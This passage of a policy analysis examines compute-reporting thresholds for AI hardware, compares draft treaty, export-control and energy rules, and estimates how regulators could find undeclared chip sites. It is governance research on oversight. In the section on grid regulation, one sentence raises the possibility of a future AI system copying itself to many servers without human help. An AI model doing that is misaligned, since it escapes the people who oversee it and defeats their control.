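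How far that is true depends on the compute that Epoch AI hasn't tracked. If half of it were in sites below 10,000 H100-equivalents, and all the tracked sites were above that size, a threshold of 10,000 would cover 73% instead of 85%. Across Epoch AI's confidence interval, the 73% figure ranges from 65% to about 90%. A regulator could narrow this range with a one-off survey of chip sales before choosing a threshold.

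In this illustration, 10,000 chips looks like a sensible threshold for a rule about the most advanced models. It covers most of the compute with a few hundred reports, and frontier runs need far more chips than that.

The share of compute covered is much less useful for a treaty in which a single site matters. A threshold of 1,000 would cover 95% of compute, but one site just below it could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The threshold for such a treaty has to be based on the calculation of training times, and the table only shows the burden it would impose.

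### Burden and proportionality

The burden of a low threshold depends heavily on what each site has to do. If the 12,000 smallest sites in the illustration each sent in a short annual statement that took two hours, they would spend a total of 24,000 hours a year. At 330 hours each, the total would be nearly 4 million. A drafter who wants a low threshold should reduce the smallest sites' duties before raising the threshold.

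The treaty draft does little of this. For every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, a government would have to report the location, chip types, quantities, connections and any available serial numbers, and update the register at least every 90 days. It would have to announce each transfer of chips 14 days in advance and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction. A university with 24 H100s might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this overly onerous because cloud customers already work that way. That may be true for a computer science department, but is less convincing for a hospital that keeps patient data on its own premises.

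The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the American chip industry's revenue, made a more general complaint about proportionality in its comments on the AI Diffusion Rule. It objected that the rule covered mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size". It also pointed out that India and Luxembourg would have had the same national quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, which a single large cloud company could have used up.

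The complaint about cluster size is partly fair. The rule's yearly allowance of about 1,700 H100s did limit quantity, but it took no account of cluster size. A retailer that put six H100s in each of 300 shops would have exceeded it with 1,800 chips, although no shop could train a large model. A developer that bought 1,600 H100s for one hall would have stayed within it. A rule aimed at large training runs should treat the developer more strictly than the retailer, and doing so requires information about where the chips are and how they are connected.

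### Small power plants that failed together

American grid regulators lowered a registration threshold after finding that small units could together cause a large problem. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes grid reliability standards under FERC's supervision. Solar and wind plants consist of many small generating units. Before the change, their owners generally had to register with NERC only if a plant's units together exceeded 75 megavolt-amperes (MVA, roughly equivalent to megawatts) and it was connected at 100 kilovolts or more.

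On 16 August 2016, a wildfire in Southern California caused short circuits on several high-voltage lines. The worst of these led solar plants in the region to cut their output by nearly 1,200 MW, although it had not disconnected any of them. NERC's investigation traced the loss to the plants' inverters, which convert a solar panel's current for use on the grid. Some had misread the grid's frequency, and others had stopped because the voltage briefly fell. Similar events followed, including one near Odessa, Texas, in June 2022 that cut solar output by about 1,700 MW.

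In November 2022, FERC ordered NERC to register the owners of unregistered inverter-based plants that together had a material effect on the grid. The new criteria, which FERC approved in June 2024, lowered the capacity threshold from 75 to 20 MVA and the connection voltage threshold from 100 to 60 kV. NERC had until May 2026 to complete the registrations, almost ten years after the fire.

The small plants mattered because similar equipment reacted to the same disturbance at the same moment, without any coordination. Small compute sites don't usually share a trigger like this, and 12,000 unrelated laboratories will not start training one model by accident. The closest equivalent is a possibility Barnett discusses, in which a future AI system copies itself to many servers without human help. Otherwise someone has to organise the joint work, so an aggregation rule and a duty on the coordinator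 deal with most cases without lowering the threshold for everyone.

NERC could wait for evidence, studying each event and adjusting the threshold afterwards, because the grid survived. Scher and colleagues want a low threshold from the beginning because they believe there might be no chance to correct it after the first serious failure of an AI treaty.

### Fixed, indexed and relative thresholds

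A fixed threshold is the easiest to understand and goes out of date the fastest, but people disagree about whether it should rise or fall. Three months after the Diffusion Rule was published, the Semiconductor Industry Association called its allowance of 26.9 million TPP outdated. The TPP of some members' products had risen nearly fourfold in two years, so the same allowance would cover fewer and fewer ordinary sales. Scher and colleagues conclude that the threshold should fall because software is improving. They estimate that each year these improvements cut the cluster size governments have to monitor to a third of what it was the year before.

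Following the first argument for two years would raise the export rule's limit from 12 million TPP to 48 million, or about 3,000 H100s, to keep the burden on ordinary customers steady. Following the second would lower it to 1.3 million, or 84 H100s, to keep the capability out of reach. A drafter has to decide which of these purposes the threshold serves before choosing an index.

An index for capability would be very hard to run. The estimates of yearly improvement that Barnett cites differ by a factor of 20, and some advances come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. Even at the slowest estimated rate, a threefold improvement a year, a threshold of 16 H100s would fall below one H100 after three years, and four months later it would equal a single top gaming card.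 The treaty draft also restricts research because its threshold would otherwise soon have to cover home computers.

An index for hardware is easier to measure, but it depends heavily on the data used. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the performance of the largest single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. After three years, a threshold that started at 1,000 H100s would reach 16,000 at the slower rate and 35,000 at the faster one. A threshold in megawatts would need a different index, since the power of the largest site has doubled only every ten months.

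A relative threshold changes automatically with the size of the largest site. For much of the period it covered, Epoch AI's older dataset included clusters that, when they began operating, had at least 1% of the performance of the largest known cluster. That was equivalent to about 1,000 H100s at the end of 2024. By November 2026, 1% of Colossus 2 was equivalent to nearly 15,000 H100s.

This works well for keeping a list of leading sites to a manageable length, but it has a serious flaw as a safety rule: a company that builds a larger data centre would raise the threshold for everyone else. A site with 10,000 H100s would have met the threshold in 2024 but not in 2026, although it could still complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in 12 days.

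A fixed threshold with a compulsory yearly review is a better choice for most rules. The review can consider both hardware and software, and the law can name events that trigger an earlier review, such as a successful large training run on sites below the threshold. The treaty draft also mentions lowering the threshold in planned stages, with governments bringing sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents under control within 10 days and sites above 10,000 in the next 30 days. This would give inspectors time to build capacity, but also give governments more time to hide smaller sites.

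### Who may change the figure

Reviewing a threshold achieves little unless someone has the power to change it. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend the threshold of 10²⁵ operations through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Under California's 2025 law on frontier AI, a state department recommends changes to the law's definitions each year, and the legislature decides whether to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security can change its threshold of 12 million TPP by issuing a new rule. It can do this quickly, as it did in November, but a later administration can reverse its decisions at the same speed.

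The treaty draft would give an international technical body the power to propose changes. If inaction posed a security risk, the body's director-general could change the cluster threshold immediately, but only for 30 days. After that, the change would need approval from an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, either of which could veto it.

This arrangement protects both countries from a technical body that goes too far, but it makes a lasting reduction difficult when one of them benefits from delay. Thirty days is also short compared with the 120 that the draft gives governments to list and move their clusters when the treaty takes effect. If newly covered sites had the same 120 days, an emergency reduction could lapse before most of them had reported. A temporary reduction should last at least until the reports are in, so that the council can review them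 before it votes.

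## One draft rule applied to five operators

A drafter can test a threshold and the rest of its rule by applying them to a few very different operators. The rule below is an invented example, meant to let a regulator identify who has enough AI hardware for a large training run.

### The illustrative rule

1. Measure: Count every installed AI chip, whether or not it is in use. Its score in H100-equivalents is its TPP, without sparsity, divided by 15,832.
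2. Site boundary: A site is all the AI chips that one holder has in a building or a group of neighbouring buildings.
3. Linkage: A holder's sites are linked if one scheduler can spread a job across them, or if they have trained a model together in the last 180 days.
4. Common control: The holder of a chip is whoever operates the computer it is in. Companies with the same ultimate parent are one holder. Anyone who coordinates a training run by independent participants counts as the holder of the chips they contribute.
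5. Floor: A holder may leave out unlinked sites with fewer than 4 H100-equivalents each, but no more than 5 H100-equivalents in total.
6. Thresholds: A holder with more than 50 H100-equivalents in total must register once a year. A holder with more than 500 on one site or on linked sites must also report every quarter.

A scheduler is the software that decides which machines run which job. To register, an operator files a one-page form listing the number and models of its chips, their locations and a contact. The quarterly report adds the links between sites, the largest customers and any joint training.

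The thresholds come from training times. About 65 H100s running at half their 8-bit speed can perform 10²⁴ operations in 180 days, and about 650 can perform 10²⁵. The draft rounds both numbers down to leave a margin. The limit of 5 in clause 5 is 10% of the lower threshold.

### The five operators and their totals

The university has three laboratories in one building, with 12 H100s each. The cloud firm has four sites with 250 H100s each, all under one scheduler. The colocation hall has 20 unrelated tenants, each with 64 H100s in its own servers. Each of the retailer's 2,000 shops has one Nvidia L4, a small card for running trained models, with a TPP of about 1,936, 24 GB of memory and a power rating of 72 watts. In the volunteer network, 3,000 home computers, each with one RTX 4090 gaming card, are training a model together.

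In H100-equivalents, the sums under the draft are:

- University: 3 × 12 = 36. It has no duties.
- Cloud firm: 4 × 250 = 1,000, all linked. It registers and reports every quarter.
- Colocation hall: 64 for each tenant. All 20 tenants register, and none reports every quarter.
- Retailer: 2,000 × 1,936 ÷ 15,832 = 244.6. It may leave out 40 shops (4.9), so its total is 239.7. It registers.
- Volunteer network: 3,000 × 5,285 ÷ 15,832 = 1,001, all linked. The coordinator registers and reports every quarter.

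The university falls outside the rule partly because the draft covers runs of up to 180 days. Its 36 H100s could complete 10²⁴ operations in about 325 days, so a drafter worried about slower runs would need a lower threshold.

The retailer's registration is harder to justify, since its cards work separately and each has enough memory to train only a very small model. But the retailer can change the software in every shop at once, and knowing that it has the cards is well worth one form a year. The draft mistakenly asks for the location of all the chips, which here means 2,000 addresses. One line saying that the cards are in shops would be enough.

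### The same operators under five other tests

The table compares the draft with five tests from existing, proposed and revoked rules. It applies the tests' arithmetic but not their other conditions. For the export rule's 12 million TPP, it assumes that restricted companies use all the computing. Operation counts are for 16-bit precision. Each H100 counts for 1 kW, and each smaller card counts for its rated power, which is 450 W for an RTX 4090.

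| Operator | Draft rule | 16 H100s per cluster | 12 million TPP across linked sites | 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre | 500 kW | 50 MW for a connected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | No duties (36) | Yes (36) | No (0.57 million) | No (3.6 × 10¹⁶) | No (36 kW) | No (0.04 MW) |
| Cloud firm | Quarterly report (1,000) | Yes (250 at each site) | Yes (15.8 million) | No (2.5 × 10¹⁷ at each site) | No (250 kW at each site) | No (1 MW) |
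| Colocation hall | 20 registrations (64 each) | Yes (64 for each tenant) | Yes (20.3 million) | No (1.3 × 10¹⁸) | Yes (1,280 kW) | No (1.28 MW) |
| Retailer | Registration (240) | Unclear (0.12 per shop, 245 together) | No (3.9 million) | No (1.2 × 10¹⁴ per shop) | No (0.07 kW per shop) | No (0.14 MW) |
| Volunteer network | Quarterly report by the coordinator (1,001) | Yes (1,001) | Yes (15.9 million) | No (3.3 × 10¹⁴ per home) | No (0.45 kW per home) | No (1.35 MW) |

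None of the five operators comes near either threshold, 10²⁰ operations per second or 50 MW. Even if all its tenants counted as one cluster, the hall would reach only about 1.3% of the computing threshold. The volunteers' cards together draw about 2.7% of the power threshold.

The retailer's result is unclear because of the draft treaty's wording. Scher and colleagues apply their limit to "any set of AI chips or networked cluster". Read literally, this wording includes chips that aren't networked, so all 2,000 cards would count together. The notes to the treaty suggest a narrower intention, because they explain the limit as a way to prevent large runs on unmonitored hardware.

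The treaty's definition of a networked cluster could also cover the shops. Machines belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if they are networked to work together, or if the connections between them add up to more than 25 Gbit/s. If the shops can exchange data with one another, 12.5 Mbit/s each is enough to reach that total, and ordinary broadband can provide it. Scher and colleagues explain that 25 Gbit/s is faster than internet connections outside data centres, but that is true of a single connection, not the sum. A limit on the speed between any two machines would avoid the problem.

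### Conditions other than size

The export rule would apply to any of the five operators only if companies from restricted countries used their computing and the chips were outside the United States. Even with such customers, the volunteer network would probably fall outside the rule, which is about data centres, because its cards are in people's homes.

The colocation hall's position is less clear. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't define "remote access", which generally means using chips in another company's data centre. A Chinese tenant with its own servers rents space and electricity from the hall, not computing, so the hall may not be giving it access to anything the rule counts. The tenant would also have had difficulty getting the chips, because section 744.23 already restricts exports for Chinese companies.

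A Chinese-owned retailer with the same cards would need about 6,200 shops to exceed 12 million TPP, even if its shops counted as linked data centres. If the cards only recommended products, the exclusion for commercial recommender systems could still exempt them. But Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that the exclusion doesn't extend to systems that include generative models. If the retailer added a shopping assistant that wrote its own answers, it could lose the exemption even with the same chips.

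An American bill on permits and electricity costs has a broader exclusion that would cover the retailer. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) explains that the bill's protections for electricity customers apply to computing loads of at least 20 MW, at one site or across several under common ownership or control. The protections exclude computing equipment that is merely ancillary to a facility with another main purpose, which clearly describes a card in a shop. In a rule on training, though, the same exclusion could exempt a carmaker with 1,000 H100s in its factory, because it depends on the building's purpose and not on what the chips can do.

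The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026), the companion to H.R. 9183, covers facilities above 50 MW only if they house and operate infrastructure for AI training, inference or "deployment at scale", but it does not define "at scale". The power threshold applies to the whole facility, so a 60 MW data centre with 64 H100s among its ordinary servers might be covered, while the cloud firm with 1,000 H100s is not. The House version was still in committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

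The draft treaty's technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology, but this exception applies only to training. The 36 H100s would still be a covered cluster even if one of the university's laboratories did medical research.

### The colocation hall and the volunteer network

The rules disagree most about the hall and the volunteers, because they differ on who should report as well as on whether anyone should.

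Under the EU's 500 kW test, the hall's owner or operator files one report, whereas the draft rule requires one from each of the 20 tenants. At half speed, one tenant would need about six months to perform 10²⁴ operations, while all 20 together would need nine days. Counting the hall as one unit therefore makes sense only if the tenants could plausibly work together, which unrelated companies have little reason to do.

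The permitting bill is closer to the EU's approach. According to Legal 500, the bill's data reporting section can treat a "group of co-located end-users" as one data centre entity. Grouping them is sensible for electricity, but the draft's 20 separate totals are better for training. However, without a matching report from the hall's operator, the regulator can't easily tell whether a twenty-first tenant is missing.

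The volunteers have about as much hardware as the cloud firm and could in principle do a similar amount of work if they all stayed connected. The 2023 order and the EU directive would not cover them because both count one data centre at a time. The draft treaty covers them because its definition includes chips "networked to perform workloads together". But the treaty would require the cluster to be in a declared facility, which is impossible for cards in 3,000 homes. In practice the project would have to stop or shrink to 47 cards.

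The illustrative rule is more lenient, requiring only the coordinator to report. This works for a project like Covenant-72B, which had a central validator. But the draft should specify which role makes someone a coordinator, because several people may write the software, recruit participants and combine the updates. The most practical choice is whoever decides which updates go into the shared model, since that person or organisation can also see how many participants there are.

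### Changing one clause at a time

Each row of the next table changes only one clause of the original draft. "Register" means annual registration only, and "report" means registration and quarterly reports. Results that differ from the original draft's are in bold.

| Change to the draft | University | Cloud firm | Colocation hall | Retailer | Volunteer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No duties | Report | Tenants register | Register | Report |
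| Measure: count chips, not H100-equivalents | No duties | Report | Tenants register | Register | Report |
| Site boundary: include all chips in a building, whoever operates them | No duties | Report | **Report (1,280)** | Register | Report |
| Linkage: delete the clause | No duties | **Register** | Tenants register | Register | **Register** |
| Common control: delete the sentence on coordinators | No duties | Report | Tenants register | Register | **No duties** |
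| Floor: delete the cap of 5 | No duties | Report | Tenants register | **No duties** | Report |
| Lower threshold: 16 instead of 50 | **Register** | Report | Tenants register | Register | Report |
| Lower threshold: 100 instead of 50 | No duties | Report | **No duties** | Register | Report |

Counting chips instead of H100-equivalents doesn't change which of the five operators must register, even though it raises the retailer's total from 245 to 2,000. It would matter if the university replaced its 36 H100s with 36 B200s, which would count as 36 × 36,000 ÷ 15,832 = 82 H100-equivalents. The university would then have to register under the original draft but not under a chip count.

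A rule that doesn't specify how to count can cause far more trouble. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, but the European Commission has never set a method for counting them. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a dispute over one platform, whose owner, Technius, first reported about 31 million users after deducting 49% for visitors who had looked at only one page. The Commission rejected the deduction and used about 62 million. Technius later revised its figure to about 37 million. In October 2026 the EU's General Court held that the Commission could reject a company's figure even without a prescribed method, provided it gave sufficient reasons.

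The word "installed" in the draft rule has a similar weakness. It is clear enough for the cloud firm, but less so for volunteers, who switch their computers off. If only 1,200 of the 3,000 cards are running at any time, they amount to 401 H100-equivalents, and the coordinator could argue that it doesn't have to file quarterly reports. For joint projects, clause 1 should count the largest number of chips that ran at the same time during the reporting period.

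Changing the site boundary turns the hall into one site with 1,280 H100s, but the draft places its duties on holders, and the site has 20. Each could reasonably say the quarterly report is someone else's job. Any rule that counts a whole building as one site has to name one party to report for it.

The linkage clause has the largest effect on the bigger operators. Without it, the cloud firm is four sites of 250, and the volunteers are 3,000 sites of a third of an H100 each. Both still register, because the lower threshold counts everything a holder has. But if the clause were worded so loosely that it linked all sites on the same private network, it would probably link the retailer's shops too. The retailer's total of 245 would keep it below the upper threshold, but a chain with 4,100 shops would have to file quarterly reports on cards that never work together.

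The wording of the control clause matters just as much for the cloud firm. A test modelled on air-pollution law would assign chips to whoever decides what they run. In the colocation hall that would still be the tenants, but in the cloud firm it would be the customers. If 25 customers rent 40 H100s each, none has more than 50, so nobody has to register and the regulator never learns about the 1,000 chips. The draft avoids this by assigning chips to whoever operates the computers.

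Deleting the cap would let the retailer leave out every shop. If the whole floor were deleted, the retailer would still register, with 245 instead of 240. In this example, the floor saves almost no work, and its cap prevents most of the damage it could do. A drafter should also be careful about calling the floor a de minimis exclusion, because an exporter could easily misread the term. In American export law, it concerns the share of American content in a foreign product, and Morrison Foerster describe the November rule as having no de minimis level in that sense.

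The lower threshold decides the results for the university and the tenants, but the exact wording matters too. If the upper threshold were "more than 1,000", the volunteers' coordinator, with 1,001 H100-equivalents, would have to report, but the cloud firm, with exactly 1,000, would not. "At least 1,000" would cover both. No wording removes such edge cases, but a drafter should avoid round numbers that match how companies buy hardware. Servers often contain eight chips, so a limit of "more than 64" would narrowly exclude anyone with eight full servers.

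The draft also doesn't specify when to count chips. Suppose the university plans two more laboratories with 12 H100s each, which would bring its total to 60. The university can't tell whether it must register when it orders the chips, when it installs them or at the end of the year. The permitting bill partly deals with this by counting a project built in phases if it can reasonably be expected to reach 20 MW when complete. For the university, it would be simpler to require registration within 30 days of installing the fifty-first chip. Larger operators could report planned installations in advance, as the American rule proposed in 2024 would have required.

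## Finding sites that were not declared

If the university installed a fifty-first chip and never registered, the register would look the same as if the university had stopped at fifty. An authority therefore needs evidence from someone other than the registered operators to judge whether its register is complete.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that training across many sites will work with little loss, so checks must reach small data centres too. They expect that a state monitoring another country without its cooperation, such as by satellite, will learn only the broad shape of that country's investment in computing and power. For small sites, an authority depends much more on business records and visits.

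### What each source can show

Sales records are the best place to start, because few companies make AI chips and a sale leaves a record whatever the size of the site. Scher and colleagues propose that authorities collect several years of records from chip makers, distributors and server manufacturers, and compare them with what operators declare. But a sales record identifies the buyer without showing where the chips are installed. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to their owners but had located the sites of only 15%.

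Import declarations help find undeclared sites in countries that make no chips. They identify the importer but don't always specify the chip model, and the chips may move after they clear customs. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, looked for diverted chips in six months of government records. It warned that its total was almost certainly too low because it could count only the chips that documents explicitly mentioned.

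Electricity data can reveal a large, steady load, but cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and refrigerated warehouses have steady loads too. Smaller loads are harder to spot. By Ansari's figures, training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kW. More efficient chips make computing harder to detect by its power use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that performance per watt improves by a factor of 1.6 a year, so computing that draws 10 MW today would draw about 2.4 MW on chips made three years from now.

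Satellite images reveal data centres mainly by showing their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that 10,000 H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on buildings that small. The chillers for 1,000 H100s look like those of a hospital or hotel, and ordinary air conditioning is enough for 100. In the one study they rely on, software that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and none of the four smaller ones. They caution that a single study doesn't establish the smallest site that can be found.

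Cloud providers' records, even if shared, would not cover companies that run their own chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests also asking the firms that supply data centres, since their records may include addresses missing from the register. A supplier is likely to remember a building with 10,000 chips but has little reason to notice a customer who bought two servers.

Whistleblowers can report a site of any size, though a small one has fewer employees who might come forward. An authority can protect and reward whistleblowers but can't control when they report, and a lack of reports is no evidence that every site has been declared. Inspections give the clearest evidence, but only about the buildings inspected.

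Scher and colleagues rate these sources by cluster size, in H100-equivalents. The table gives their ratings for a government searching its own territory.

| Source | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Sales records | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |
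| Interviews and informants | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |
| Whistleblowers | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Somewhat | No rating | No rating |
| Electricity data | Somewhat | No rating | No rating | No rating |

The drafters based these ratings on judgement, not measurement. The top row is less reassuring than it looks, because the other sources are needed to check the mandatory reports.

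The drafters want authorities to find clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day of the treaty, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. These deadlines seem to be based on how long a cluster of each size would need for a banned training run, since they closely match those times. There is little evidence that authorities could search that fast.

### Comparing chips sold with chips declared

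An authority can estimate how much its register has missed by subtracting every chip it can account for from the chips that entered the country. Suppose that a country's records show, in H100-equivalents:

- sold or imported, less exports: 500,000
- declared by operators: 472,000
- retired and destroyed: 12,000
- in stock, not yet installed: 8,000

gap = 500,000 − 472,000 − 12,000 − 8,000 = 8,000

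The number of undeclared sites this gap could account for depends on the threshold. If the threshold is 1,000 chips, each undeclared site above it has at least 1,001, so 8,000 chips could supply at most seven such sites.

| A site must register above | Most undeclared sites that 8,000 chips could fill |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 7 |
| 100 | 79 |
| 16 | 470 |

If the figures are right, the authority can be sure, without inspecting anything, that it has missed no site above 10,000 H100s, but it can't be sure of this for lower thresholds. Some of the 8,000 unaccounted-for chips may belong to small holders who don't have to declare them, and short statements from these holders would shrink the gap.

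The figures are never exactly right, though. An error of 2% in the sales total is 10,000 chips, more than the whole gap. The true gap could then be as large as 18,000, enough for one site above 10,000, or as low as minus 2,000, meaning that the declared, retired and stored chips outnumbered the chips the country had received. A negative gap usually results from double counting, such as a tenant and a building's operator both declaring the same servers, or from unrecorded imports.

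Officials can easily forget to count chips in stock. A letter from Senator Cotton's office repeats a report that American officials found export-controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre. An official who compared imports only with running chips would have counted those as missing. The authority should record where such chips are and check again later in case someone has installed them.

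Worldwide, there are still too many untraced chips to rule out large undeclared sites or many small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would still have no known owner after further tracing. If each is roughly equivalent to an H100, they could fill 99 sites with more than 10,000 chips each, or nearly 59,000 sites above the treaty draft's threshold of 16.

Investigators have also had to explain an apparent shortfall of chips at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to Epoch AI, reporting by Bloomberg suggests that the company has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported from Nvidia. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

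The American investigation of Megaspeed used much the same sources as a reconciliation would. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024, sought Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials a month later, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. If investigating one well-known importer takes this long, an authority can't expect to resolve hundreds of small gaps quickly.

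### How many sites to inspect

A gap doesn't reveal where the missing chips are. Suppose that the authority has a list of N candidate buildings, that D of them contain an undeclared site, and that inspectors visit n buildings chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one undeclared site is

P = 1 − C(N − D, n) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. When D is small compared with N, this is close to 1 − (1 − n/N)^D. With a single undeclared site, it is exactly n/N, so a 95% chance of finding that site requires visiting 95% of the buildings.

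The next table shows how many inspections are needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one site. The first row uses 500 candidates, the approximate number of data centres above 10 MW according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The 5,000 and 20,000 are assumptions within the ranges that Koopmanschap and Barten give. The million in the last row is a guess, because a load of 16 kW could belong to almost any business.

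| Threshold (H100s) | Candidate buildings | Inspections if 1 site is undeclared | Inspections if 10 are undeclared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 475 | 130 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 4,750 | 1,300 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 19,000 | 5,200 |
| 16 | 1 million | 950,000 | 259,000 |

A team that inspects two buildings a week covers about 100 a year. Five teams could search for a single site of 10,000 H100s within a year. Searching for a single site of 100 H100s, the lowest threshold, would take 190 teams, which makes random inspection impractical at that size.

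The last column shows fewer inspections because it covers finding at least one of the ten sites, and finding all ten is much harder. The 130 inspections in the first row would find 2.6 of the ten sites on average, and the chance of finding all ten is about one in a million. Random inspections can therefore show that a register is incomplete, but they are a poor way to complete it. The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognise a site when they visit it. If they do so only 90% of the time, even visiting every building gives a 90% chance of finding any given site.

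Choosing well which buildings to inspect helps far more than adding inspectors. Suppose analysts use sales and electricity records to pick 400 of the 20,000 candidates in the third row, and their list has a 60% chance of including the one undeclared site. Inspecting all 400 then gives a 60% chance of finding it, compared with 2% for 400 buildings chosen at random.

Combining sources improves the list of sites most when the sources fail for different reasons. Satellite images and electricity data add little to each other for small sites, because the heat that cooling equipment removes comes from the same electricity that the meter records. A sales record or a whistleblower's report doesn't depend on either kind of data.

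### American surveys of power use

In 2024 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), which collects the country's energy statistics, identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It then began a survey of mining companies under emergency powers, but halted it after members of the industry sued. They called the survey rushed and invasive, according to CNA. The EIA also agreed to destroy the answers it had already received. A regulator that plans to count compute sites should establish its legal authority to collect the information before it starts a survey.

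The EIA is moving more slowly with data centres. In March 2026 it announced pilot surveys in Texas, Virginia and Washington State, with more states to follow. The first questions were about backup power and fuel, not chips. The agency's administrator hopes to combine the results before launching a regular national survey.

Texas went further in August 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott paused approvals of large new data centres until the state's main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), had completed an audit. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026) describes a survey of more than 250 questions, including some on ownership. ERCOT sent the survey to 247 projects requesting at least 75 MW and 214 requesting between 25 and 75 MW, and respondents had to confirm that their answers were accurate.

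By 3 December, 95% of the 461 projects had responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage*, leaving about 23 that had not. Developers had failed to answer earlier state surveys on water use. The pause probably explains much of the difference, since developers waiting for a grid connection now had a reason to help finish the audit.

But the response rate covers only projects that ERCOT already knew about. KERA News' *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) explains that the pause doesn't apply to data centres that generate all their own power, lie outside ERCOT's grid or already had approval. The survey also leaves out sites below 25 MW, which is enough to power about 25,000 H100s. A 95% response is therefore good evidence about large new loads on one grid, but it doesn't show that Texas has found 95%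 of its compute sites.

ERCOT also asked the developers to let it publish each project's energy and water use, noise levels and coordinates. Only six projects had agreed by 3 December. ERCOT has since offered to publish the county instead of the exact location, but it won't list the projects that keep their answers private. Without a full list, neighbours and researchers can't point out missing sites, which limits the survey's value as a check. ERCOT is due to present its findings on 17 December.

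A list can also overstate how many sites exist. More than 1,800 Texas projects were waiting for a grid connection in August, and both ERCOT and the industry thought many were unlikely to be built, according to KSAT's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). A register of compute sites should list planned sites separately from working ones, or its total will include hardware that doesn't exist.

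### Malaysia's plan to count chips

On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that companies planning data centres would have to disclose who operates them, where they are, how much power they use and how many AI chips they bring in, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that Johari later limited the requirement to chips subject to American export controls. The narrower requirement is enough for a government that wants to stop the re-export of restricted chips, but it leaves a gap of unknown size in a register of compute, because AI chips outside those controls can still contribute to a training run. The government expects to put its data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027.

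The ministry also had no details yet of the operators' customers in China. An analyst told the newspaper this was understandable, since colocation operators may have little idea who ultimately uses the computing. *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners* reports that the ministry has described Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, as a tenant that brought its own servers and AI chips into a data centre. If the law requires only the building's operator to report chip numbers, it could easily miss such a tenant. At the end of November, Johari urged Nvidia to be open about its buyers. Nvidia's sales records would let Malaysia make the comparison it can't make with import figures alone.

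Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* objects that power use can't reveal the number of chips. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, but either may draw less in practice. The power used by other server equipment and by cooling also varies. Suppose a data centre draws 10 MW, with a PUE between 1.1 and 1.7, and AI chips take between 50% and 70% of the power that reaches its computing equipment. That is enough to run between about 2,900 B200s and 9,100 H100s at their rated power.

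The objection is a good reason not to estimate chip counts from megawatts, but power use can still show that a declared figure is false. Running 50,000 H100s at full speed takes 35 MW for the chips alone, so a data centre drawing 10 MW can't be doing it. If a data centre declares 5,000 H100s but draws only 0.5 MW for months, the chips may be idle, in boxes or somewhere else. Someone has to go and count them to find out which. Tom's Hardware likewise concludes that reliable checks would require physical inventories or a way to track individual chips.

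### Signs that a count is failing

An unusually large number of sites just below the threshold is a warning sign. Suppose that about 20 sites would normally fall into each band of 100 H100s around a threshold of 1,000, but the register shows 41 sites with 900 to 999 and only five with 1,000 to 1,099. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Some operators may have lawfully bought fewer chips to avoid the paperwork, while others may have reported fewer than they have or divided one site into two. An authority can look for this pattern only if operators below the threshold also submit short statements.

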